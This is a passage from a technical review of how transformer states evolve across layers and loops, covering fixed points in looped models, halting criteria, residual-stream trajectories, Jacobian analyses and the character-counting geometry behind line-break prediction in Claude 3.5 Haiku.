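on every loop. Plotted layer by layer, the path is a cycle, but plotted once per loop it is a single point. Unlike a limit cycle, it is an ordinary fixed point observed more often.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues found that the layers along this path often go through stages similar to those of an ordinary transformer. They also found that attention became constant from loop to loop as the model reached the fixed points. Once the state has fully converged, another loop repeats the previous one exactly and can't improve the answer, so the useful computation must happen before then. Stopping the model after different numbers of loops would show when the answer stops changing.

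The form of the motion may also depend on chance in training. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained networks with the same architecture and objective to the same accuracy, and found that their dynamics differed qualitatively and depended strongly on the starting weights. Some networks had a fold, and others had a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. The difference affects speed. After a fold, the state lingers where the fixed points used to be, for a time that grows predictably as the system gets closer to the fold. This relation was absent in the networks with a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, where the state circled.

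Kim's networks show that the task does not require an orbit, just as Qian and Pehlevan showed that integrating evidence does not require a line attractor. A particular network may still depend on its own orbit. We can't determine whether it does from equal accuracy across networks, because each network may have come to rely on whatever dynamics it acquired.

### States that settle on the wrong answer

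Looped language models often get worse when they run for longer than in training. To find out why, Yang and colleagues trained a single transformer block, repeated four times, to add four-digit numbers. They then ran it for many more loops and plotted its states.

The result depended on where the block rescaled its state (*normalisation*). When the block normalised only each layer's input, the running sum in the residual stream kept growing and took the state far beyond the range in which the block worked. When it normalised the sum itself, the state remained bounded and settled, but at values that gave wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed in both cases. Changing the type of normalisation or adding layers before and after the loop made little difference.

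Varying the number of loops at random during training helped, and networks of the first type now stayed accurate far beyond the number of loops they had seen, although their states kept drifting. A state can evidently keep moving in ways that do not affect the answer. Since the bounded networks settled but gave wrong answers, convergence was neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness on this task.

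Yang and colleagues wanted both at once. Their method, STARS, keeps the random number of loops and adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\|Jv\|^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight (0.1 in the main experiments), $J$ is the Jacobian at the loop where training stops, and $v$ is a vector of length 1. The penalty is meant to reduce the spectral radius. Repeatedly multiplying a random $v$ by $J$ and rescaling it would turn it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, but the researchers use only one step to save computation.

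With one step, the published algorithm penalises the stretching of a random direction. Averaged over all directions in a space of $D$ dimensions, that is

$$\mathbb E\,\|Jv\|^2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2$$

which can be small when the spectral radius is not. For example, a diagonal Jacobian with one eigenvalue of 1.1 and 999 of 0.1 has an unstable direction, but its average penalty is only 0.011. The method may still work, since training that shrinks $J$ in general will tend to shrink its largest eigenvalue too. A low penalty does not prove that a state is stable, however.

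On addition, the network trained with STARS settled quickly and kept 100 per cent accuracy for any number of loops, so this task needs no lasting orbit or drift. The researchers also fine-tuned Ouro, a looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table gives Ouro's average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks.

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
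| Original Ouro | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS raised the peak and halved the decline after it, but eight loops were still worse than four. If the state had settled on the right answers by the fourth loop, the extra loops would have done no harm. So the language model has either not reached stable fixed points or reached some that give wrong answers. Part of the improvement came from varying the number of loops. A stronger penalty made the addition network fail to learn. STARS shows that a model can do as well or better with less motion, but because it changes the weights during training, it cannot show what the motion contributed in the original model.

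### Removing the oscillation while the model runs

Park and Rusch intervened on two small trained models without changing their weights. The models solve puzzles such as Sudoku and do not generate text. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) stops when its state stops changing. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) combines a slow high-level module with a fast low-level one. Near a correct solution, FPRM's state typically jumped from one side of the fixed point to the other, with a median turn of 179.7 degrees per step. HRM's state spiralled in, with a median turn of 3.9 degrees.

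The researchers divided the displacement from the fixed point into the slow oscillation $u$ and everything else, $e$. To a linear approximation,

$$u_{t+1} = S u_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = A e_t + B u_t$$

Because $u$ is measured along left eigenvectors, it evolves independently of $e$, but it still drives $e$ through $B$. Even a small $B$ can make $e$ decay much more slowly. With $A = 0.5$, $S = -0.95$, $B = 0.1$ and $e_0 = 1$, $|e|$ falls below 0.001 after 10 steps without the oscillation ($u_0 = 0$), but takes 83 steps when $u_0 = 1$.

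Park and Rusch tested this by waiting until a network was close to its solution, halving or removing $u$ once, and then letting the network run normally. In both models, the rest of the state responded as the Jacobian predicted. Removing the oscillation reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. FPRM's answer stayed the same, so its oscillation at this late stage is a slowly fading by-product that delays settling. They selected fixed points where an oscillation was the slowest mode, so the result explains those cases but not every slow approach to a fixed point.

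Park and Rusch ran a second experiment to test whether the oscillation matters earlier. They halved the alternating part of every update in FPRM from a chosen moment on.

| Intervention | Change in final accuracy (percentage points) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating direction, before the answer had stabilised | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Other direction with equal energy removed, before the answer had stabilised | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
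| Alternating direction, after the answer had stabilised | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

The same kind of motion thus seems to help find the answer at first and to be unnecessary later. The evidence is weaker for the early role. The first interval is wide and overlaps the second, so alternation may not matter much more than other motion. The researchers also estimated the early direction from recent updates, not from the Jacobian at the solution, so it may not be the same mode that slows the network at the end. For HRM there is only the late test, which doesn't show whether its spiral contributes to the solution.

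Researchers could apply both tests to the orbits in Huginn, with the same control for intervention size. A plot of the trajectory could not replace these tests, because FPRM's useful and useless oscillations look alike.

### When a settled state means a finished answer

A model that stops when its state stops changing needs a threshold for how small an update counts as no change, but an update can be small even when the state is far from the fixed point. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a state at distance $d$ from the fixed point moves by $|1-\lambda|\,d$ in one step. The table shows how far away the fixed point is when the state moves by 0.01.

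| Leading eigenvalue | Motion | Distance to the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fast approach | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | Slow drift | 1.0 |
| −0.99 | Alternation | 0.005 |
| Magnitude near 1, angle 3.9 degrees | Slow spiral | 0.15 |

A single threshold on update size stops some models too early and others too late. A state that drifts slowly toward a fixed point makes small updates while it is still far away, whereas a state that alternates around the fixed point still makes relatively large updates when it is close.

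Even exact convergence guarantees only that further loops will not change the output. On Sudoku, FPRM halted on every puzzle, but 8.9 per cent of its answers were wrong. Because it always halted, halting could not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Park and Rusch's own model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), uses a better criterion. Each token's vector can rotate in a way that, by construction, does not affect the output, and the halting test ignores this rotation. For example, if a state circles the origin while its radius settles at 2, and the output depends only on the radius, the answer is final even though the state keeps moving. On the Sudoku puzzles, convergence was an excellent sign that QRR's answer was correct. The model halted on 98.0 per cent of the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent of those answers were correct. Its overall accuracy was 97.9 per cent, so it solved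 almost none of the puzzles on which it failed to halt. It halted after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM.

That reliability does not necessarily extend to other designs. When the researchers forced all tokens to share one rotation, the model still solved 91.3 per cent of the puzzles but never met the halting test. On mazes with a single solution, QRR's rate of wrong halts was 1.5 per cent, only slightly below FPRM's 1.8. The researchers also set the threshold separately for each task. Anyone using convergence as a stopping signal would have to measure, for each model and type of problem, how often settled answers are right and how often unsettled ones are wrong.

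A further difficulty is that a looped language model loops separately for each token it generates, whereas a puzzle model's state contains the whole answer. A settled state in a language model therefore means that more loops would not change the probabilities for the next token. The state could settle completely at the first word of a long derivation, when the model still has almost all of the reasoning to do.

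## Following the residual stream from layer to layer

An ordinary transformer has no single update rule whose fixed points we could look for, but its residual stream still traces a path through the layers. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded this path in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 32-layer open-weight model, and analysed it as neuroscientists analyse a population of neurons. They reported strong continuity between layers and rotations in single units, both of which a sum of random numbers also produces. They also reported that the stream tended to return to its path after being perturbed.

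### Why successive layers resemble each other

Fernando and Guitchounts ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They recorded only the last token's vector, twice per layer, before attention and before the feed-forward network. This gave 64 successive states per passage, each made up of 4,096 numbers, which they call units.

They correlated each unit's values in successive states across the passages. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. The researchers found this surprising because the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. But each layer adds its output to a copy of the previous state, and copying preserves the values along any set of axes.

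Suppose that an addition is uncorrelated with the state and has $q$ times its variance. The correlation between the old and new states is then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q}}$$

so $r$ exceeds 0.8 whenever $q$ is below 0.56. If every step adds an independent random number of the same variance, the correlation between states $l$ and $l+1$ is $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$. It rises from 0.71 at the first step to 0.95 at the tenth and 0.99 at the last. Correlations that start high and increase with depth therefore do not require any coordination between layers. Correlations were higher across the attention steps than across the feed-forward steps, which probably means that attention changes the state less.

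Each step also became longer with depth, especially in the last third of the model. This acceleration seems to be learned. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) studied more than 30 language models and found that the state's length grew roughly exponentially with depth in most of them, whereas untrained networks took steps of about equal length. The steps probably lengthen because each layer normalises its input, so a late layer has to add a longer vector to change the direction of an already long state.

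A third measurement, mutual information, is harder to interpret. It captures any statistical dependence between two quantities, and it fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. For Gaussian variables it should have risen too, from 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.16 at 0.95. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model redistributes information across dimensions. However, their published formula adds up probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells. If their program did the same, the computed value could fall just because larger activations spread the density more thinly.

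### Counting rotations

For each unit, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the activation against its rate of change across layers and added up the angles the path turned through. The paths made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They likened the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are closed paths that a state can follow repeatedly but that nearby states move away from.

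In this kind of plot, almost any fluctuation turns clockwise. When the rate is positive, the point lies in the upper half and moves right, because the value is rising. When the rate is negative, the point lies in the lower half and moves left. In a smooth series, every peak and every trough therefore adds half a clockwise turn. A made-up series shows this: 0, 1, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 6, 8, 7, 5, 4. It has two peaks, one trough and no regular period. If the rate at each point is half the difference between its neighbours, the plotted points are:

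| Value | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The path through these points turns clockwise at every step, by 540 degrees in total. The next table shows how changing the order affects the count.

| Treatment of the series | Clockwise turns |
|---|---|
| Original order | 1.5 |
| Reversed order, rates recomputed | 1.5 |
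| Values shuffled to 3, 7, 1, 4, 8, 2, 3, 6, 0, 5, 4, 3, rates recomputed | 2.8 |
| Plotted points shuffled without recomputing the rates, average over all orders | 0 |

Running a real orbit backwards would reverse its direction of rotation. Here the direction stays the same, because it comes from plotting a quantity against its own rate of change. (In jPCA, the two axes are separate patterns of population activity, so the direction is not fixed in advance.)

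The last row is zero for any data because every shuffled order is as likely as its reverse, which turns equally far the other way. Fernando and Guitchounts do not say whether they recomputed the rates after shuffling, but their average of about zero suggests that they did not, since shuffled values with new rates still turn mostly clockwise. Shuffling also destroys the smoothness of the series, so even a careful version of this control could not distinguish an orbit from an ordinary smooth fluctuation.

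A fairer surrogate is a random walk, which adds an independent random step at every layer and has no orbit. On average, half of its 62 interior states are peaks or troughs, which would give 15.5 turns if all of them were clockwise. Some are not, because the walk is jagged. For four successive Gaussian steps $b_0$ to $b_3$, the path turns anticlockwise when

$$b_0b_2 + b_1b_3 > b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

which has a probability of $(2-\sqrt2)/4$, or about 15 per cent. The expected number of clockwise turns, minus anticlockwise ones, is then

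$$15.5 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.146) \approx 11$$

The reported average of 10.74 is therefore about what a random walk would produce. A stricter surrogate would also match each unit's step sizes and the correlation between its successive steps. Even a count well above what that surrogate produces would not establish a periodic orbit. A unit's next value depends on the other 4,095 units, and the next layer has different weights, so there is no reason to expect a unit that returns to an earlier value to repeat its earlier path.

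A later conference abstract, also titled *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), no longer mentions periodic orbits or rotation counts. This omission is not a retraction, since the abstract gives no reason for it and a short abstract has to leave things out.

### Two dimensions out of 4,096

The abstract also omits an analysis in which Fernando and Guitchounts trained a network called an autoencoder to compress each state into two numbers and then reconstruct the state from them. The average path through this two-dimensional space curved at first and then straightened, and the distances between layers grew. Reconstruction improved abruptly after the first few layers.

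The growth of the states across layers can explain much of this. Training the autoencoder minimised squared error, and a state ten times as long can contribute a hundred times as much error, so the late layers dominated training. An autoencoder can also bend its two-dimensional map in any way that still allows reconstruction, so a curve in the map need not correspond to a curve in the residual stream. PCA on the states of all layers together has the first problem too, because the longest states largely determine its axes.

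In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) report an experiment suggesting that such plots emphasise the less important part of the motion. They split each feed-forward output into a part parallel to the current state, which changes the state's length, and a perpendicular part, which changes its direction. In models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, keeping only the perpendicular part preserved most of the prediction quality, while keeping only the parallel part was about as harmful as removing the feed-forward output entirely.

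### What returned after a push

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the path corrects itself. They laid a grid over the plane of the first two principal components and converted each grid point into a full vector:

$$x = \mu + z_1 p_1 + z_2 p_2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state over all passages and layers, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two components, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the grid coordinates. While the model processed a single sentence, they replaced its state at a chosen layer with one of these vectors and followed the next 12 half-layer steps. Besides changing the position in the plane, this set the other 4,094 components to their averages, which removed most of what distinguished that sentence from any other.

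The two versions of the study describe the results differently.

| Layer of the push | Full paper | Conference abstract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highly variable, often ending far from the normal path | Pull towards the initial state |
| 7 | Robust recovery | Pull towards the initial state |
| 15 and 23 | Robust recovery | Consistent flow, but not towards the original position |
| 31 | Even more variable than after layer 0 | Consistent flow, but not towards the original position |

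The full paper's summary places the attraction in the lower layers, but its results section reports the most robust recovery in the middle layers. The versions agree clearly only on layer 7. The abstract calls the result preliminary and leaves open whether training or the architecture produces it.

The method itself could also produce a return. Fernando and Guitchounts write that they replaced the activations at the input to the attention layer. If the replacement did not also change the copy of the state that bypasses attention, the model would have added the original state back immediately.

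If they did replace the whole state, we can follow the displacement $\delta_l$ between the pushed and normal runs:

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + f_l(x_l + \delta_l) - f_l(x_l)$$

When a layer writes the same output in both runs, the displacement does not change. The pushed state can still appear to recover, because the shared additions make both states longer. For example, if a state of length 10 is pushed by 10 at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the pushed and normal states is 0.71. If the layers then extend the normal state to length 40, the cosine rises to 0.97, although the displacement still has length 10. Normalisation can contribute to this effect, since a push that only lengthens a state leaves the next layer's input almost unchanged.

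But neither effect makes the absolute positions converge. If every layer wrote the same output for every state, all the arrows in the plane would be parallel. Arrows that point back towards one place therefore suggest that the layers respond to the displacement, provided the bypass was replaced too. They might respond this way only because an averaged, unnatural input leads to a generic output. Pushing untrained networks and using real states from other sentences instead of averaged ones would test this.

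Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of correction in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added vectors for particular concepts to the residual stream of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between the disturbed and normal states returned towards 1, which the stream's growth could explain. But the displacement's projection onto the injected direction also decayed roughly exponentially, and it would have stayed constant if later layers had not responded to the disturbance.

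A displacement can decay along one direction and still have an effect, because later layers can turn it into changes in other directions. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences, the model could identify the sentence with up to 88 per cent accuracy, against 10 per cent by chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer. The disturbance had evidently affected other parts of the state before it faded along its original direction.

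Attractors also seem uncommon in these flows. Mudarisov and colleagues worked out when a direction in the residual stream would be an equilibrium of a simplified layer. They conclude that the feed-forward network usually keeps states apart through saddle-like and rotating flows and rarely creates stable equilibria.

### Paths that become straighter

Another line of research concerns the path from word to word. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took the idea from research on vision, where a straighter neural path may make the next image easier to predict. At each layer, they calculated the step between neighbouring tokens, $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the angle between successive steps:

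$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{|v_k|\,|v_{k+1}|}\right)$$

The angle measures how much the path bends from token to token, with zero meaning a straight path, and is then compared across layers. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the average angle over 8,408 sentences fell from the first layer to the middle layers, but it did not fall in an untrained copy. The decrease was larger in larger models, and sentences that the model completed itself had straighter paths than the human originals.

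The paths are nonetheless far from straight. The average angles were roughly 110 to 120 degrees, and independent random points give 120, because each point ends one step and begins the next. Hosseini and Fedorenko propose that the model could predict the next state by continuing in a straight line. If all steps have length $s$, the squared error of that prediction is

$$|v_{k+1} - v_k|^2 = 2s^2(1 - \cos c_k)$$

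Predicting no change gives a squared error of $s^2$, so continuing the line is better only when the angle is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, continuing the line gives a squared error 2.7 times as large as predicting no change. The model might still extrapolate within a few dimensions, but extrapolating the whole state would not work. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) similarly finds that direction barely persists from one word to the next at the layer most relevant to prediction.

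Straightening depends on the content of the text. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found straightening in the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, and shuffling the tokens reduced it. They then gave the model random walks on a hidden 6 × 6 grid with a word at each position. As the walks grew longer, the model got better at predicting which words could come next, and its paths became straighter. But when the model learned a task from a few question-and-answer pairs, straightening did not correlate with whether it could solve the task. Straightening is therefore not a general mechanism of learning from context. None of these studies tested whether bending or straightening a path changes the model's predictions.

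Aubry and colleagues measured straightness over depth instead. They gave every step between layers a length of 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance from start to finish, so a straight path scores 1. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. For a model with 32 layers, steps at right angles to one another would score $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, and an average cosine of only 0.025 between steps would lower the score to the trained average of 4.25. Training makes these paths straighter, but successive layers still write in very different directions.

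### What the Jacobians add

Jacobians also cover small perturbations that would never occur in ordinary text. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They also analysed OLMo before training, a control that their first study lacked.

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues were complex, which they interpret as evidence that the layers work through rotation. But most eigenvalues of a large random matrix are also complex. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) gives the expected number of real ones as approximately $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ for an $n \times n$ matrix. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is about 51, so 98.8 per cent are complex. Adding the identity matrix for the residual connection shifts every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves this share unchanged. The share is therefore not evidence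 of learned rotation, although the size of the imaginary parts might be.

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to see how a small change to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output. They calculated the product's *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a change has a sizeable effect. It was about 7 in Llama and 6 in Gemma. In OLMo it fell from 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so most of this narrowing comes from training.

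They also showed that the bottleneck depends on more than the eigenvalues. A matrix is *non-normal* if its eigenvectors are not at right angles, and such a matrix can amplify a push even when all its eigenvalues imply decay. When they removed the non-normal part of every Jacobian but kept the eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from 7 to 45. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 216, so the bottleneck depends on the learned structure of the non-normal part.

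Two simplifications limit these results. The researchers passed each token through a layer as if it were the only token in the text, so attention could not use earlier tokens. They also altered matrices averaged over 1,000 passages instead of altering a running model. The bottleneck is a property of this linear approximation, and its effect on a real prompt remains to be measured.

### Predicting the effect of a push

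A random walk matches the correlations and rotation counts in Llama but has nothing else in common with it. The random walk predicts that a perturbation to the residual stream at any layer will persist unchanged to the last layer. Testing that prediction would immediately distinguish the random walk from a better model of Llama, whereas plotting unperturbed paths might not. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is therefore stronger evidence for a model than reproducing such a plot, because the prediction can fail and must hold for states that Llama would not have reached by itself.

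A good linear fit between adjacent layers does not meet this standard. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier research that found an almost perfect linear relationship between adjacent layers. Because each layer adds its output to the existing state, a map that copies the state already fits well.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested predictions about pushes directly. They used ten tasks with two classes each, such as positive and negative reviews. At every layer, the difference between the average last-token states of the two classes gave a concept direction $v_l$. They then linearised each layer around the states that real prompts produced and kept only 32 dimensions, one for the concept direction and 31 chosen to follow where a push along it spreads. If $r_l$ is the displacement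 in these dimensions and $u_l$ the size of the push, the reduced model is

$$r_{l+1} \approx \bar A_l r_l + \bar B_l u_l$$

Multiplying the matrices from layer $k$ onwards predicts the *gain* $g_k$, the change in the final concept score per unit of push at layer $k$. The score is the position of the last token's final state along the concept direction. To measure the real gain, Nettasinghe and Joseph added a small push at one layer of the full model, subtracted the same push in a second run, and compared the scores. They tested the reduced model on different prompts from those used to build it.

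In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains across layers was 0.99 or 1.00 for every task they show. The best layer for a push varied between tasks, and the model also predicted broad plateaus and uneven profiles. The average agreement improved with model size:

| Model | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
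| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Some of this success is guaranteed, because for a very small push on the same prompt, the product of the full Jacobians is correct by the definition of a derivative. Holding the other tokens fixed also introduces no error here, since the last token cannot influence earlier ones. The more impressive results are that 32 dimensions were enough and that the predictions carried over to new prompts and to pushes of finite size. However, correlations don't reveal errors in the overall scale of the gains. A useful baseline would be a model in which every layer copies the push unchanged, so that the gain is $v_L \cdot v_k$, where $v_L$ is the final concept direction. The evidence for improvement with model size comes from only three models in one old family.

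The reduced model was also useful for designing interventions. Suppose someone wants to change the concept score by $\Delta y$ while keeping the sum of the squared pushes, which Nettasinghe and Joseph call energy, as small as possible. The best push at each layer is proportional to that layer's gain:

$$u_k = \frac{g_k}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,\Delta y$$

With gains of 1, 2 and 3 in three layers, changing the score by 1 takes 0.071 units of energy with this schedule, 0.083 with equal pushes, and 0.111 with a push at the last layer alone. In the full GPT-2-large, the calculated schedule used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target. Equal pushes often required two to five times as much, and pushing only the last layer often required ten times as much. The experiments measured an internal score, so they do not show how much the generated text would have changed.

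## How a language model counts the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited length. To predict such text, a language model has to work out where each line will break, although its input is a list of token numbers that doesn't show how many characters each token has. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found a curve in the residual stream that represents the number of characters since the last line break, and the attention heads that read this curve, so they could predict the effect of moving the state along it.

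### From tokens to a line break

In one test text, lines have at most 50 characters. The last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model correctly breaks the line. When the researchers changed the sentence so that the next word was "tin", the model wrote it on the same line. The model therefore needs the current character count, the length of the next word, and the line width, which it has to infer from earlier lines.

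For a systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. When the researchers averaged the model's states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95 per cent of their variance. The model therefore does not seem to store the count along a single direction, even though a linear decoder recovered the current count from an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

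They also described the same activity with *features*, which are 10 million directions learned by a program that rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. Ten features tracked the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two or three were active, and their relative strengths gave the position on the curve between them.

Each attention layer contains several heads with their own weights, and heads in the first two layers build the curve. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the last line break and writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. Further along the line, it attends to recent tokens and writes an estimate of about 40, adjusted for their length. Other heads make this switch at different distances from the line break. Each first-layer head's outputs lie along an almost straight line, and adding the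 outputs of these heads produces a curve. Five first-layer heads together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model then has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a *query* and each earlier token's vector by another to get a *key*. It attends most where the dot product of query and key is largest. The matrices of what Gurnee and colleagues call a *boundary head* rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If both curves were circles with 150 positions, 2.4 degrees apart, the dot product for count $i$ and width $w$ would be

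$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(2.4^\circ \times (w - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the head's offset. The result is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. One such head cannot determine the remaining space, because its output is the same on either side of the peak.

| Characters remaining | Head with offset 5 | Head with offset 15 |
|---|---|---|
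| 2 | 0.992 | 0.855 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
| 15 | 0.914 | 1.000 |

Haiku has the same difficulty. One of its boundary heads gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining in the line. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates values that a single head's output does not.

In the model's late layers, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from averaged states and tested it on real text. It scored 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its errors occurred because Haiku predicted a different word from the one in the text.

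### Why the curve ripples

Layers normalise their inputs, so a model gains little by storing large counts as very long vectors. Suppose that every state must lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. On a straight line from −1 to 1, 150 counts are only 0.013 apart. A circle has more room, and a curve that also oscillates in further dimensions has more still. One such curve uses waves that complete one, two and three cycles:

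$$v_n = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 3}\,(\cos\theta_n, \sin\theta_n, \cos 2\theta_n, \sin 2\theta_n, \cos 3\theta_n, \sin 3\theta_n), \qquad \theta_n = \frac{2\pi n}{150}$$

The table's last column shows how often the nearest count would be wrong if noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 disturbed the state in every direction.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|
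| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 | 74% |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 | 30% |
| Curve with three waves | 6 | 0.090 | 2% |
| A separate axis for each count | 150 | 1.41 | 0% |

Giving each count its own axis would be the most accurate, but it would use 150 dimensions for one number. The six-dimensional curve gives up some accuracy to use fewer dimensions, which causes ripples in the similarity between counts. The cosine similarity is 0.90 for counts 5 apart, falls to −0.44 at 30, rises to 0.00 at 50 and falls again to −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in Haiku.

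A curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the width. If each were stored along a straight line, their dot product would be proportional to $i \times w$, which has no peak where the two are equal.

As in the dispute over motor cortex, smoothness alone could produce the helix in the PCA plot. The evidence that Haiku uses the curve comes instead from the weights of the boundary heads and from interventions.

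Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells because each is active over a limited range. The ranges widen at higher counts, as they do in the brain's representation of number. Features that respond to the remaining space resemble boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. The researchers call these analogies imperfect. A place cell is a single neuron, whereas a feature is a direction across many units and depends on the program used to find it. A bigger difference is that the fly's compass maintains its bump of activity through feedback between neurons, while Haiku estimates the count again at each token by attending back along the line. Similar tuning is therefore no reason to expect an attractor, and the line-break experiments did not test whether a disturbed count returns to the curve.

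### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the count's subspace from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Deleting a random subspace of the same size served as the control. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" text without changing the text, by subtracting the average state for the true count and adding the average for another:

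$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Changing only the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Replacing the model's estimate of the remaining space at a later stage also changed its prediction.

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They found similar helices in several model families, though three components were usually enough to describe them and the count was easiest to decode in later layers than in Haiku. Larger models did not always predict line breaks better. GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7 per cent of them correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. These measurements are only correlational.

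*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that track how much of a sentence remains when a user asks for a certain number of words. The same heads help the model predict a random string's length from earlier examples. When the researchers replaced the states at the ends of two long strings with states from shorter ones, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The keys and queries of these heads lie on aligned curves, as in Haiku.

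Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, which gives the most detailed numbers. They removed the three principal components of the averaged counts at layer 5. With lines 150 characters wide, the average error in placing a break rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. Removing three directions that linear decoders used to read the count as a helix had little effect at the widths used to train the decoders, so the model could evidently obtain the count from other directions. As in Langdon and Engel's RNN, a good decoder did not identify the directions that most affected the network's output.

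Todd and colleagues then tested whether improving the curve would improve the model's counting. They trained small additions to the model's weights to move its states towards an ideal helix, without showing it the correct line breaks, and compared this with training on other targets.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| The correct next token | 4.6 |
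| An ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, along one direction | 7.9 |
| An ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |

The researchers regard the improvement as support for the geometric account. It shows that a better internal count leads to better line breaks, but the helical shape contributed little, since training the model to store the count along one direction worked almost as well. A helix in random directions produced nearly half of the improvement. When the researchers copied only the three improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so training must also have changed something outside those coordinates.

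### Adding numbers by rotation

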